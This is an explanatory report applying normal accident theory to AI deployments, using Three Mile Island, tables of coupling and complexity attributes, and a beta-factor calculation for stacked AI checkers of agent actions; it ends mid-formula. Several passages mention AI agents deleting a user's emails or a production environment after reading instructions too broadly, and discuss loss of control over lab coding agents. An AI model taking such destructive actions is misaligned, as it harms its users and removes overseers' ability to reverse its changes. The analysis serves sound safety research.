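# Tight coupling and interactive complexity as predictors of dangerous AI deployments

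## Normal accident theory and its two measures

Normal accident theory is an account, from the sociology of organisations, of why some technologies have serious accidents that careful management cannot rule out. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He traced such accidents to two properties of a system: its parts affect one another in ways nobody planned (interactive complexity), and a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can stop it (tight coupling). Artificial intelligence is now used in many kinds of system, and the question is which of two ways of forecasting where it could cause a catastrophe is more informative. In a count-based forecast, accidents increase with the number of deployments. In a structure-based forecast, the risk depends on the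 system around each deployment, so one AI system controlling the valves at a chemical works may matter more than a million that draft letters.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

A reactor like those at Three Mile Island has two loops of water. The primary loop carries heat away from the nuclear fuel under high pressure. Water in the secondary loop absorbs that heat in the steam generators and boils, and the steam drives the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary loop in the plant's second unit stopped. An unsigned *Book Review* of Perrow's book, written for a university course on entropy and human activity, says the probable cause was about a cup of water that leaked past a seal and produced a false control signal.

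Emergency pumps started within seconds, but the valves on both emergency lines were shut, probably since a test two days earlier, so no water got through. A maintenance tag hid one of the two lights that showed the valves were shut, and nobody noticed the other. Without that water to remove heat, pressure in the primary loop rose and a relief valve opened, as its designers intended. It should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out of the reactor.

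The fourth failure was a control panel light that led the operators to think the relief valve had closed when it was still open. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators also misjudged the water level in the reactor vessel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel had no water gauge of its own because it was always full in normal operation. Operators instead judged the vessel's level from the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the primary loop. Steam bubbles forming around the fuel pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was emptying. Because the operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, they cut back the emergency cooling water. More than a third of the coolant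 drained away in the first hundred minutes. The relief valve stayed open for two hours and twenty-two minutes, until someone thought of shutting a backup valve behind it.

Perrow (2001) summarizes the theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. He counts the same four failures and notes that three had happened before. The fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, presumably the light. The crew could easily have handled any one failure alone. Together they created a situation that trained people could not understand for more than two hours, and over half the core melted.

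The eight minutes without emergency feedwater, before an operator found the shut valves, had no significant effect on the physical outcome, but they distracted the crew. This arguably supports Perrow's argument, which is at least as much about what people can understand under pressure as about equipment.

The harder dispute is over blame. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on safety research, quotes a line from Perrow's book as typical of him: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." The Commission blamed both, finding that deficient training had left the operators unprepared and that their improper decisions helped turn a minor incident into a major accident. Perrow remarks that people at every level of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, so Three Mile Island is an imperfect example of an accident that happens despite everyone's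 best efforts. He claims that even if they had tried hard, an accident would still have happened sooner or later. A single accident cannot establish this counterfactual, so his argument has to rest on the general properties he drew from Three Mile Island.

### Two lists of attributes

Perrow, as quoted in HiddenCove's blog essay *When Accidents Are Normal*, calls an interaction complex when one component affects others outside the normal production sequence, whether or not anyone designed it to. He calls coupling tight when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two items. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) approaches the subject from safety engineering and adds the observer to the definition, locating complexity in unplanned sequences of events that people either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Complexity therefore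 has little to do with size. Even a system with ten thousand parts is linear in Perrow's terms if the parts are in a row, each acts only on the next, and all are in plain view.

He describes each property with a list of attributes, each paired with its opposite. The plant and university examples below mostly follow him and the course review, while the household examples are only illustrations.

| Complex system | Linear system | Example |
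|---|---|---|
| Proximity of unrelated parts | Parts stand apart | One explosion disables two subsystems that share a room |
| Common-mode connections (several parts depend on one) | Dedicated connections | One heat exchanger serves two subsystems, and both suffer when it fails |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A chemical plant warms an early stage with waste heat from a later one |
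| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Only one specialist can run a machine; in simpler work a neighbour steps in |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound swells to a howl |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, separate controls | Cutting emergency water keeps the pressurizer from filling and also starves the core |
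| Indirect information | Direct information | A crew infers the water in the reactor from the level in another tank |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | A chemical process works, though nobody can fully explain why |

The second list describes coupling.

| Tightly coupled system | Loosely coupled system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Delays are possible | A chemical reaction runs at its own pace; a letter can lie overnight in a sorting office |
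| The order of steps never varies | The order can change | Advanced physics must follow basic physics; a history course fits any year |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Alternative methods exist | A dam makes electricity one way; a carmaker can buy in a part it usually makes |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack is possible | A ward with exactly enough nurses is in trouble when one falls ill |
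| Buffers and backups exist only by design | Buffers turn up by luck | A reactor has the pumps its designers installed; an office with a broken printer borrows next door's |
| Substitutes are few and designed in | Substitutes turn up by luck | An aircraft engine burns the fuels its makers allowed for; a university finds another dean |

The last two rows of the coupling list are about backups. Tightly coupled systems often have very good ones, but only those that somebody thought of beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can improvise with whatever is available. A tightly coupled system therefore has no backup designed for a failure that nobody imagined.

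The two lists also overlap, since scarce substitutes appear on both. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, because a change in one part quickly alters many others. A system can therefore rate high on both measures partly because a single trait was counted twice. The differences between systems are also a matter of degree. According to the course review, most interactions are linear even in systems prone to these accidents, perhaps 90% compared with 99% in other systems.

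### The chart

Perrow charted interactions on the horizontal axis, from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling on the vertical axis, from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Nuclear plants are in the top right quarter, with complex interactions and tight coupling.

A dam is linear and tight. When part of it gives way, engineers can see what is happening and why, but they cannot keep the failure from bringing down other parts. A university is complex and loose. Its teachers, students and departments affect one another in unplanned ways, which the university values, but it can replace an absent lecturer, reverse a bad decision or let a student take courses in another order. An assembly line is in the remaining quarter, linear and loose, since a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

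The assembly line is hard to place on the chart. The course review uses it to illustrate tight coupling in a linear system, because a line that doesn't react promptly to a fault will turn out a long run of defective goods. Other lines are loosely coupled. A factory can stop one station for an hour if it keeps bins of spare parts between stations, but not if it keeps no stock. The industry is therefore a poor guide to a system's place on the chart, and anyone using the chart to forecast needs to look at the particular installation.

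A system's position on Perrow's chart can also change. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine. In his view, most systems become less complex when they can. The chart has no units, and Perrow's critics argue that its concepts are too poorly defined to test.

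### Coupling as a test of time

The list for coupling becomes easier to apply if one restates it as a question about time. A failure is contained if people or safety devices can detect it, diagnose it and act on it in less time than it takes to spread:

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < spread time

This inequality is this report's restatement, not Perrow's, but it stays close to how his readers explain him. The course review does not count a system as tightly coupled if things happen slowly "on the scale of human thinking times". *Normal Accidents* (2019), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's (AHRQ) summary of the book, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain period once they have begun. Perrow's attributes fit the inequality fairly well. Slack and buffers lengthen the time a failure needs to spread. A fixed order of steps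 and a single method reduce the possible actions, and when no action is possible, the left side is effectively infinite.

Three Mile Island, the best-known accident in a tightly coupled system, shows what the restatement adds. A hundred alarms sounded within minutes, and the decisive action, shutting a backup valve, was simple. The damage spread slowly by industrial standards, and the first signs of ruptured fuel rods came at roughly 6 a.m., about two hours after the pumps stopped. The operators did not shut the valve until 6.22 a.m. because interactive complexity prolonged their diagnosis. They had also shortened the time available by throttling the emergency water because of a wrong diagnosis. The restatement explains more definitely than the chart how the two properties work together, since it shows that coupling limits the time operators have to respond while complexity lengthens the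 time they need to find the fault.

The test is weak because engineers can time a drill for a failure they have imagined, but can't measure in advance how long a crew will need to understand an unforeseen combination of failures. A system that fails the test on familiar faults is certainly tightly coupled, but one that passes may still fail on an unfamiliar fault.

### System accidents, component failures and catastrophes

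Perrow calls an event an accident only if it damages a whole subsystem or more. If the damage stays within a single part or unit, he calls it an incident. He divides accidents by how they unfold. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a path that people anticipated. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated.

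System accidents are a small minority even in the nuclear industry, which gave rise to the theory. According to the course review, American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that about 10% of these concerned accidents and that perhaps 5% to 10% of the accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, or at most 1% of reports, and nearly all did little harm. Component failure accidents are far more common everywhere, and Perrow considers them preventable. He attributes their persistence to production pressure, investigators who find it convenient to blame the operator, and arrangements that leave the public to bear the consequences.

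Neither axis of the chart measures catastrophic potential, the greatest harm a system could do if it failed. Perrow says that the catastrophic potential of the systems in the top right quarter is evident, but this is because the reactors and chemical plants he put there hold substances that can kill a great many people. A complex and tightly coupled system with nothing harmful in it can repeatedly have system accidents without hurting anyone.

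A high potential for catastrophe rarely becomes an actual one. The gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures. Hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had existed for decades, and the US government counted 17 releases in America over twenty years that could have been as bad. Those releases lacked the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind and a crowd of people nearby with no warning. The chemical plant at Flixborough in England blew up in 1974 on a Saturday, when few workers were there. At Three Mile Island, a hydrogen explosion loaded the containment building to half its design strength, yet the NRC puts the average extra dose to the two million people around the plant at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

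Perrow's article reviews four famous disasters that followed his book (Bhopal, the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill) and concludes that none was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in every case. If he is right, the worst accidents of the 1980s came from ordinary failures in systems with great catastrophic potential, not from interactive complexity. Tight coupling may still have mattered, since an ordinary mistake also needs a way to spread. Perrow gives the dam as an example of a system in which one failed component is enough to cause a disaster. On this evidence, coupling and catastrophic potential together seem to predict where a disaster could happen better than complexity does, though four cases are few and Perrow classified them himself.

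### Central and local control

The two properties also require conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only people at the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole system. Interactive complexity requires local control, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of small failures that combine in odd ways. Perrow thinks it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, which suits designers and managers, and he saw no clear solution short of costly redesign.

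The Three Mile Island accident does not settle whether central or local control would have worked better. Shortly after 6 a.m., a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked on a conference call with managers whether the backup valve was shut, and was told that it was. Testimony conflicts on whether this question prompted the closure or a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. Perrow credits someone who had just arrived. Either way, the idea seems to have come from someone who had not spent two hours believing the wrong explanation, and neither a rule for central control nor one for local control guarantees that such a person will be there.

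### What the theory predicts

Normal accident theory predicts that a system that remains both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have some accidents caused by interactions of failures that its designers did not foresee and its procedures and training did not cover. Perrow argues that no amount of care will eliminate such accidents, because every part can fail, including parts added for safety. New safeguards also create new interactions. Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as an example, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

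Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent. The course review quotes his line, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." An accident can be close to certain across a fleet of plants and still be unlikely at any one of them. If a plant has a constant chance *p* of a system accident each year, the chance of at least one in *n* plant-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of one in a thousand, a single plant that runs for thirty years has about a 3% chance of an accident, and a hundred such plants have about a 95% chance of at least one between them. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactors had accumulated some 500 years of operation, fewer than 35 of them in plants of that size, and Perrow argued that the industry had not run long enough to show its true risks.

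A forecast of accidents must also account for the amount of use. Structure affects whether the probability of failure, *p*, can ever reach zero and how far a failure will spread, while the number of deployments supplies *n*. Perrow also relies on the amount of use when he forecasts a rate, expecting more air disasters because there are more flights. Structure-based and count-based forecasts compete only over whether structure or the number of deployments varies more from place to place.

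The theory does not predict when an accident will happen, how often accidents will happen, or how many people they will kill. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a note on an aviation case, points out that a property of a system is a standing condition and some event has to set the accident off, so the theory gives no date. It gives no rate because Perrow supplies no value for *p* and says that production pressure raises the number of small failures from which an accident can start. These omissions make the theory hard to refute, because it is consistent with both a long safe record and a sudden accident. Perrow did revise his view somewhat after the year 2000 date change, when many computers failed separately without bringing one another down. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one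 aircraft, better than whole economies.

Dulac and colleagues also object to the word "inevitable." They argue that Perrow treats backups, which do add complexity, as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also substitute a harmless material, simplify a design, or fit a ship with lifeboats without predicting every way it might sink. The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute Perrow's conditional claim, because he also wants designers to simplify and decouple such systems, or else scale them back or abandon them. He and his engineering critics disagree about how often anyone will accept the lost efficiency.

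A different challenge comes from the high-reliability school, whose researchers include Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini. They study organisations that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents, and they credit those records to training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. If that explanation holds for complex and tightly coupled systems, good organisation can make up for a dangerous structure.

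## How AI components could change coupling and complexity

Even if good organisation can make up for a dangerous structure, it matters whether AI makes the structure more dangerous. Since 2018 several writers have argued that it does, because AI moves systems towards the top right of Perrow's chart, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. They argue from the properties of the technology and from single examples, not from accident rates.

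### The case that AI moves systems towards the dangerous quarter

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), by the legal scholar Maas, gives an early version of this argument. Maas argues that AI systems are opaque. Nobody can formally prove how a neural network will behave, and engineers cannot rehearse every real situation in a simulator, so operators have to infer what the system is doing from its overall behaviour. In trading, computer security and war, AI systems also act on one another so quickly that an error is hard to stop even after someone has seen it. The people who build and run these systems have goals besides safety. A team with a release date has reason not to report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident quiet because the details would reveal how its system works. Finally, competition pushes rivals to release systems they have barely tested.

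Only opacity and speed correspond to Perrow's two axes. Mixed goals and rivalry are better seen as reasons why organisations give up slack. Maas concludes that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, but this goes further than his own examples support. His argument is strongest for fast systems that face an opponent, and he also describes settings where the danger is modest. A court that uses a sentencing algorithm still works slowly enough for its staff to notice errors. In health care and transport, everyone involved benefits from safe operation and so has a reason to share lessons.

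Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, build a scoring method on the idea of coupling. They treat the link between an AI system's output and anything it affects as coupling, and they ask the analyst to score each affected target separately. In a chemical plant, the same output can be seen as a software signal, an electrical current, the movement of a valve, a flow of fluid and a change in a reaction, and each can go wrong with different consequences. For the system as a whole, they record the delay before an output takes effect, how much of the system's state operators can observe, how often operators look, and how easily they can correct a fault. These four factors fit a time-based test of coupling, since the delay is the time available and the other three determine how much of it people use.

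They then combine coupling and interaction in a grid, where tight coupling scores "catastrophic" with complex interactions but only "medium" with linear ones. The score also depends heavily on the target. A robot vacuum cleaner's movement around a house gets a medium score, but the cleanliness of the floor gets a low one, because a floor gets dirty slowly. They estimated the worst damage from the robot's movement at a few hundred dollars. Later, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to help. Since two specialists underestimated the harm a vacuum cleaner could do, estimates of catastrophic potential in larger systems need wide margins.

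*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) contains the best-known placement of AI on Perrow's chart. It puts "Current AI" in the complex and loosely coupled quadrant, along with universities, and "Future AI Models" in the complex and tightly coupled one. Its example of complexity is machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps with a check at each, whereas one neural network now does the whole job and offers no point at which to check. Bianchi and colleagues called the coupling loose because few systems at the time fed one model's output into another, and they expected that to change. A conference panellist had suggested putting a language model in a self-driving car, which would connect the model to the brakes and steering.

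Bianchi and colleagues also add two measures, the easy availability of AI models and their incompleteness, meaning that a model works only up to some level of accuracy. They credit the idea of incompleteness to Chan's workshop paper *Loss of control* (2021), which also applied normal accident theory to AI. Chan argues that a model can do harm in use because it performs poorly on data unlike its training data.

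Perrow placed plants and institutions on his chart, not types of component, so placing "AI" there is questionable. A valve, for example, has no position of its own, because it may be part of a reactor or a garden hose. Bianchi and colleagues call the AI of their day loosely coupled, but they describe voice assistants as tightly coupled to services such as credit cards, after children ordered toys through one without their parents' knowledge. Both descriptions can be right, because the coupling of AI, like that of assembly lines, depends on the installation.

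### What write access changed

An AI system has write access when it can change something in another system, for example by deleting a file, altering code or sending a payment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants by their function, which is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. It dates the earliest ones to the second half of 2023, months after Bianchi and colleagues published their chart, and warns that more autonomy means more potential for accidents from badly worded or misinterpreted instructions.

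Two years later this was a recognised type of risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors of AI systems, has a separate category for AI agents. Its examples include an agent with deletion access that interprets an instruction too broadly, and an agent that works too fast for anyone to check each decision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a safety researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her emails.

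Giving an AI system write access tightens coupling because the system can then act without a person's approval. When a chatbot suggests deleting old messages, its user has to read the suggestion, agree with it and press the button, and can catch a mistake at any of those steps. An agent with access to the mailbox can delete the messages without those checks. How much this matters depends on whether someone can undo the change. If a company backs up its files every hour, it loses at most an hour's work to a mistaken deletion, but without a backup it loses the files permanently.

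*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) studies a coding agent inside an AI laboratory. It defines control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the laboratory's code and infrastructure "within the time window required" to prevent serious harm. This definition essentially describes tight coupling, because the same agent making the same changes would be under control if the laboratory released them slowly enough for people to reverse them.

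An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, objects to describing such failures as the machine's decision. An AI system can delete a production environment (the live version of a company's software) only because people defined its permissions, designed its training and approved its deployment. The objection is mainly about accountability, but it also applies to forecasting, because an analyst can check a system's permissions in its settings before an accident happens.

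The 2023 forecast was partly right. Some AI systems have since moved up the chart, but others, such as a model that drafts text for a person to edit, have stayed where Bianchi and colleagues put them.

### Perrow's attributes, one by one

An AI component can push almost every attribute in Perrow's two lists in either direction. Most of the examples below are illustrations, not recorded cases. The first table covers interactive complexity.

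| Attribute of complex systems | How AI can add to it | How AI can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity of unrelated parts | Two unrelated jobs share one agent's working memory, and text from one alters its behaviour in the other | A camera system warns a driver who comes too close to a pipe |
| Common-mode connections | Many services call one model, and an outage stops them all | A separately built model takes some jobs off a program that everyone shared |
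| Interconnected subsystems | An agent with accounts in mail, billing and stock control joins systems that had no link | One model replaces a chain of programs that passed data to one another |
| Limited substitutions | Staff forget how to do the job by hand | A model does part of a scarce specialist's work |
| Feedback loops | A model learns from data that its own earlier decisions shaped | A model detects a swing in temperature early and damps it |
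| Multiple and interacting controls | One instruction to an agent changes settings in several systems | A model warns that closing one valve will starve another line |
| Indirect information | Operators read a model's summary and stop looking at the instruments | A model compares many gauges and picks out the faulty one |
| Limited understanding | Nobody can trace why a model produced an output | Engineers try a change on a learned simulation first |

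The same change can make a system more linear in one way and more complex in another. The single translation network that Bianchi and colleagues describe is more linear than the old chain of programs because it has fewer links between programs. But it also lost the checks between steps, so its users have less direct information about where an error began.

| Attribute of tightly coupled systems | How AI can add to it | How AI can reduce it |
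|---|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | An agent acts within seconds where a clerk took a day | An early forecast gives operators time to slow the process |
| The order of steps never varies | Each model in a chain needs the output of the one before | A planning program works out a new order after a breakdown |
| Only one method reaches the goal | A firm scraps the manual procedure once the automated one works | An agent finds another supplier or route |
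| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | A firm keeps only the staff it needs while the model is working | A model does routine work and leaves trained people free for emergencies |
| Buffers and backups exist only by design | An automated process halts at a case its designers left out | A general-purpose agent improvises with tools meant for something else |
| Substitutes are few and designed in | Competing products all depend on the same few models | A firm replaces one language model with another |

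Improvisation is the most unusual entry, because Perrow found buffers that happened to be available only in loosely coupled systems. An agent that can work around a broken tool brings some of that flexibility into software. But each workaround is also an unplanned interaction, so the agent loosens the coupling by adding complexity.

Staffing depends more on management than on the technology. A hospital that uses a model to read routine scans has more slack if it keeps its radiologists and less if it lays them off.

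### When AI adds slack

The clearest worked example of added slack is a hydrogen fuelling system for ships. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) examines a model, built by other researchers, that predicts 200 seconds ahead whether leaking hydrogen will reach the lower flammability limit, the lowest concentration at which it can burn. Without the forecast, an automatic emergency shutdown acts once the gas passes the limit. The forecast gives control room operators a little over three minutes to trigger other safety barriers, which may avoid the shutdown.

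Flehmig and colleagues then compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. By the usual risk calculation, the second design is safer because the added parts reduce missed warnings. They doubt that this gain is guaranteed, because the extra parts also give operators more to understand and can contradict one another. Suppose a crew has 200 seconds to respond to a warning, and needs 90 to understand it and 60 to act on it. If the monitor casts doubt on the forecast and the crew spends two more minutes deciding which to believe, it runs out of time. These crew times are invented, and Flehmig and colleagues offer their own case as a demonstration, without measurements of real operators.

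AI tools that speed up diagnosis can also mislead operators. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot with a module that explains its failures in plain language. The module was right about 90% of the time, its mistakes stayed within closely related categories, and its explanations helped inexperienced users fix the problem. But an instrument that gives wrong information can be worse than none, as happened at Three Mile Island, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that a system that reports only that something has malfunctioned is easier to repair than one that gives a misleading reason. An explanation tool therefore reduces diagnosis time on average but may lengthen it in the unfamiliar cases that normal accident theory is about.

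Williams and Yampolskiy also doubt that people can take over when automation fails. The more a system does by itself, the less attention operators pay to it and the less practice they get, so a person who takes control in an emergency is poorly informed and out of practice. They recommend a backup that does not use AI wherever operators cannot easily correct the AI or take it offline. More broadly, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats some loss of control as commonplace and aims for systems that can absorb it, reset and rebuild. This slack has to come from the surrounding organisation, because the AI component cannot be its own backup.

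### Counting pairs and shared failures

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that theories like Perrow's might one day yield quantitative principles for delegating work to several AI systems. Nobody has such a principle yet, but two simple calculations show what it would have to include.

Adding AI components to a system could make it more complex by increasing the number of possible interactions. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs that someone would have to check. Ten components make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 100 make 4,950. The Three Mile Island accident required a combination of four failures, and the number of possible sets of four grows much faster, from 210 among ten components to 230,300 among 50.

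If ten programs are connected in a row, they have nine links between neighbours. Giving an AI agent read and write access to all ten adds ten links and puts every pair of programs within two steps of each other. An out-of-date entry in the stock list can then change what the agent writes in the accounts. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) examines unanticipated effects that emerge between AI components, and gives the example of an electricity grid run by many AI systems where one mistake causes a widespread blackout. It describes research on such risks as only beginning.

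The pair count is only an upper limit on how many pairs of components can affect each other. Most pairs never do, and careful permissions prevent many interactions that would otherwise be possible. The formula also gives a pair of spreadsheets the same weight as a pair of reactor controls.

The other calculation concerns common-mode connections. Engineers often put several checkers in a row so that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three AI checkers each miss 1% of an agent's dangerous actions, and any one of them can block an action. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss a given dangerous action is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

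Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model when parts share causes of failure. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures hits all the parts at once and that the rest are independent. With *k* checkers that each fail with probability *q*, the chance that all fail together is approximately

β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]ᵏ

For *q* = 1%, *k* = 3 and β = 5%, the shared term is 0.0005 and the independent term is less than 0.000001. With both terms added, about 500 of every million dangerous actions would get past all three checkers, compared with one if the checkers failed independently.

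Adding checkers beyond the second hardly helps. Two checkers both fail in about 5.9 of 10,000 cases, three all fail in 5.0, and ten still all fail in 5.0, because extra checkers don't remove the failures common to all of them. Designers can lower the rate further only by improving each checker or making the checkers less alike. These figures assume an illustrative 5% for β, the share of a checker's failures that are common to all the checkers, and researchers have since measured how often different models err together. Three copies of the same model reading the same misleading document could have a β near 1, which would make them little better than one copy.

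Maas recommends using a variety of AI architectures to insulate networked systems from sudden crashes, which in this model amounts to lowering β. He shares Perrow's worry about added safety devices and adds that they encourage people to trust the system too much. In the 2003 Gulf War, American-made Patriot air defence systems shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying them, and he argues that operators in that position may approve even wrong requests out of habit. An operator who believes whatever the screen shows will repeat its errors, so a human checker can also share a machine's failures.

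### Opacity inside a model and interaction between parts

The weakest step in the case against AI is the inference that opaque models make a system interactively complex. Perrow's complexity is about how parts affect one another, and a model can be impossible to interpret without affecting anything in an unexpected way. If a program misreads an X-ray and a doctor gives the wrong treatment as a result, this is a component failure accident, because everybody can see how the error reached the patient even if nobody knows why the program erred. Parts that are easy to understand can also interact in complex ways. A heater and an air conditioner in the same room can work against each other, even though both have simple thermostats that anyone could explain.

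Perrow used "common-mode failure" for failures that come from shared parts. Maas applies the term to AI systems because people cannot tell whether an error began in a sensor, the training data or a hostile input. That uncertainty is a different problem, which could slow diagnosis even in a system with no shared parts.

It seems more useful to count a large model as one part whose inner workings are poorly understood than as a system of interacting parts. GPT-3, the language model that Bianchi and colleagues cite, has 175 billion parameters, but they do not break one by one, and no operator manages them separately. Perrow's list already covers poorly understood parts under limited understanding. The choice still depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Perrow's admission that people could argue endlessly about the line between a part, a unit and a subsystem,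 and they advise repeating the analysis with different lines.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) makes the related complaint that AI safety research has concentrated on the inside of the AI component. He cites earlier work showing that technical components alone cannot explain accidents, which also depend on how people use the component and what else it interacts with. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) restates a lesson from safety engineering, that an accident can occur even when no component has failed. If this is right, a forecaster will learn more from a diagram of what the model is connected to than from its error rate.

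Opacity matters more in an agent than in a classifier. An image classifier sends its output along a fixed path, so engineers can map that path in advance even if they can't explain the output. An agent chooses its tools as it runs, and which systems it connects may depend on the wording of a request or the content of a web page. If engineers can't predict what the model will do, they can't map those connections in advance. The inference that opaque models make systems more complex was therefore doubtful for most models of 2018 to 2021, but it is much more plausible for agents with broad access.

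### Epistemic accidents

Many AI failures may be better described as epistemic accidents, which Downer (2010) defines in *Anatomy of a Disaster* as accidents that occur because a technological assumption proves wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it. These accidents require neither tight coupling nor interactive complexity.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots managed to land. Boeing had designed the skin as a grid of small panels bounded by straps that would stop a crack and let one panel flap open harmlessly. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that a fatigue crack could not grow from an undetectable size to that length between inspections. In one test of this belief, they pressurised and depressurised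 half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended working life, without producing a major crack.

The test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had flown for years in warm salt air, and flaws in its bonding let water in between the metal sheets. Tiny cracks formed along a line of rivets and suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. In Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident and therefore preventable. Downer disagrees, because nobody had grounds to doubt the assumption that the straps would stop a crack until the roof came off.

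Downer compares epistemic accidents with normal accidents. Both are unforeseeable, but normal accidents are more likely in complex, tightly coupled systems, and epistemic accidents are more likely in highly innovative ones. The coincidence at Three Mile Island would probably never happen again, whereas another 737 as old as Aloha's would probably have failed the same way. Engineers learned little about valves from Three Mile Island, but the Aloha accident changed their understanding of metal fatigue, and Downer writes that no similar accident has followed.

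The parallel with AI is close when a model does well in tests but badly in use, a problem that Bianchi and colleagues take from Chan. Developers assume, usually with some justification, that the test data resemble the world, and the assumption fails somewhere they did not check. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an earlier case, the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. During long steady periods, a controller received too little information, so its estimates drifted until it suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation gave it enough information to correct the estimates, and it settled down again. Designers could not predict this "bursting" because it appeared only when a controller was attached to real machinery. Once they understood it, they could reduce it with specific safety measures, which fits Downer's account of how engineers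 learn from epistemic accidents. The case also fits a second category, since Perrow's list includes feedback loops like the one between controller and machinery.

Some AI failures do not disprove any reasonable belief about the technology. Facebook's software once translated "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it. People who use translation software know that it makes mistakes, and the police acted on output that needed checking. An agent that deletes data after misreading an instruction may be another example, because published lists of risks now include this possibility.

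Downer's idea fits failures that begin inside a model better than Perrow's does, because it explains surprise without needing any interaction between parts. Perrow's fits better when failures arise among agents and the systems they can change. Structure still matters when a failure begins inside a model, since the model's connections determine how far the error travels, but Perrow's chart cannot show where the error will arise. Downer's measure for such failures is innovativeness, and AI compares badly with aviation on it. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composites because they would have lost decades of experience with metal. A firm that replaces its language model with a newer one discards much of what it has learned about the old one's failures.

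Recurrence matters most for forecasting. Each 737 had to age before its skin could crack, so cracks in the oldest aircraft gave some warning about the rest. Every copy of an AI model, however, has the same flaws from the day of its release, and the more people use the model, the sooner someone is likely to run into one.

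## When the number of deployments predicts accidents

Copies of an AI model share their flaws, so a forecast of accidents can reasonably start by counting deployments.

### The sum of expected accidents

Suppose an analyst sorts AI deployments into kinds, such as office assistants and chemical plant controllers, and decides what counts as a severe accident, for example one that kills at least ten people. If there are *n*ᵢ deployments of kind *i*, and each has a chance *p*ᵢ of causing a severe accident in a given year, the expected number of severe accidents per year is the sum over all *k* kinds:

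*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*p*ₖ

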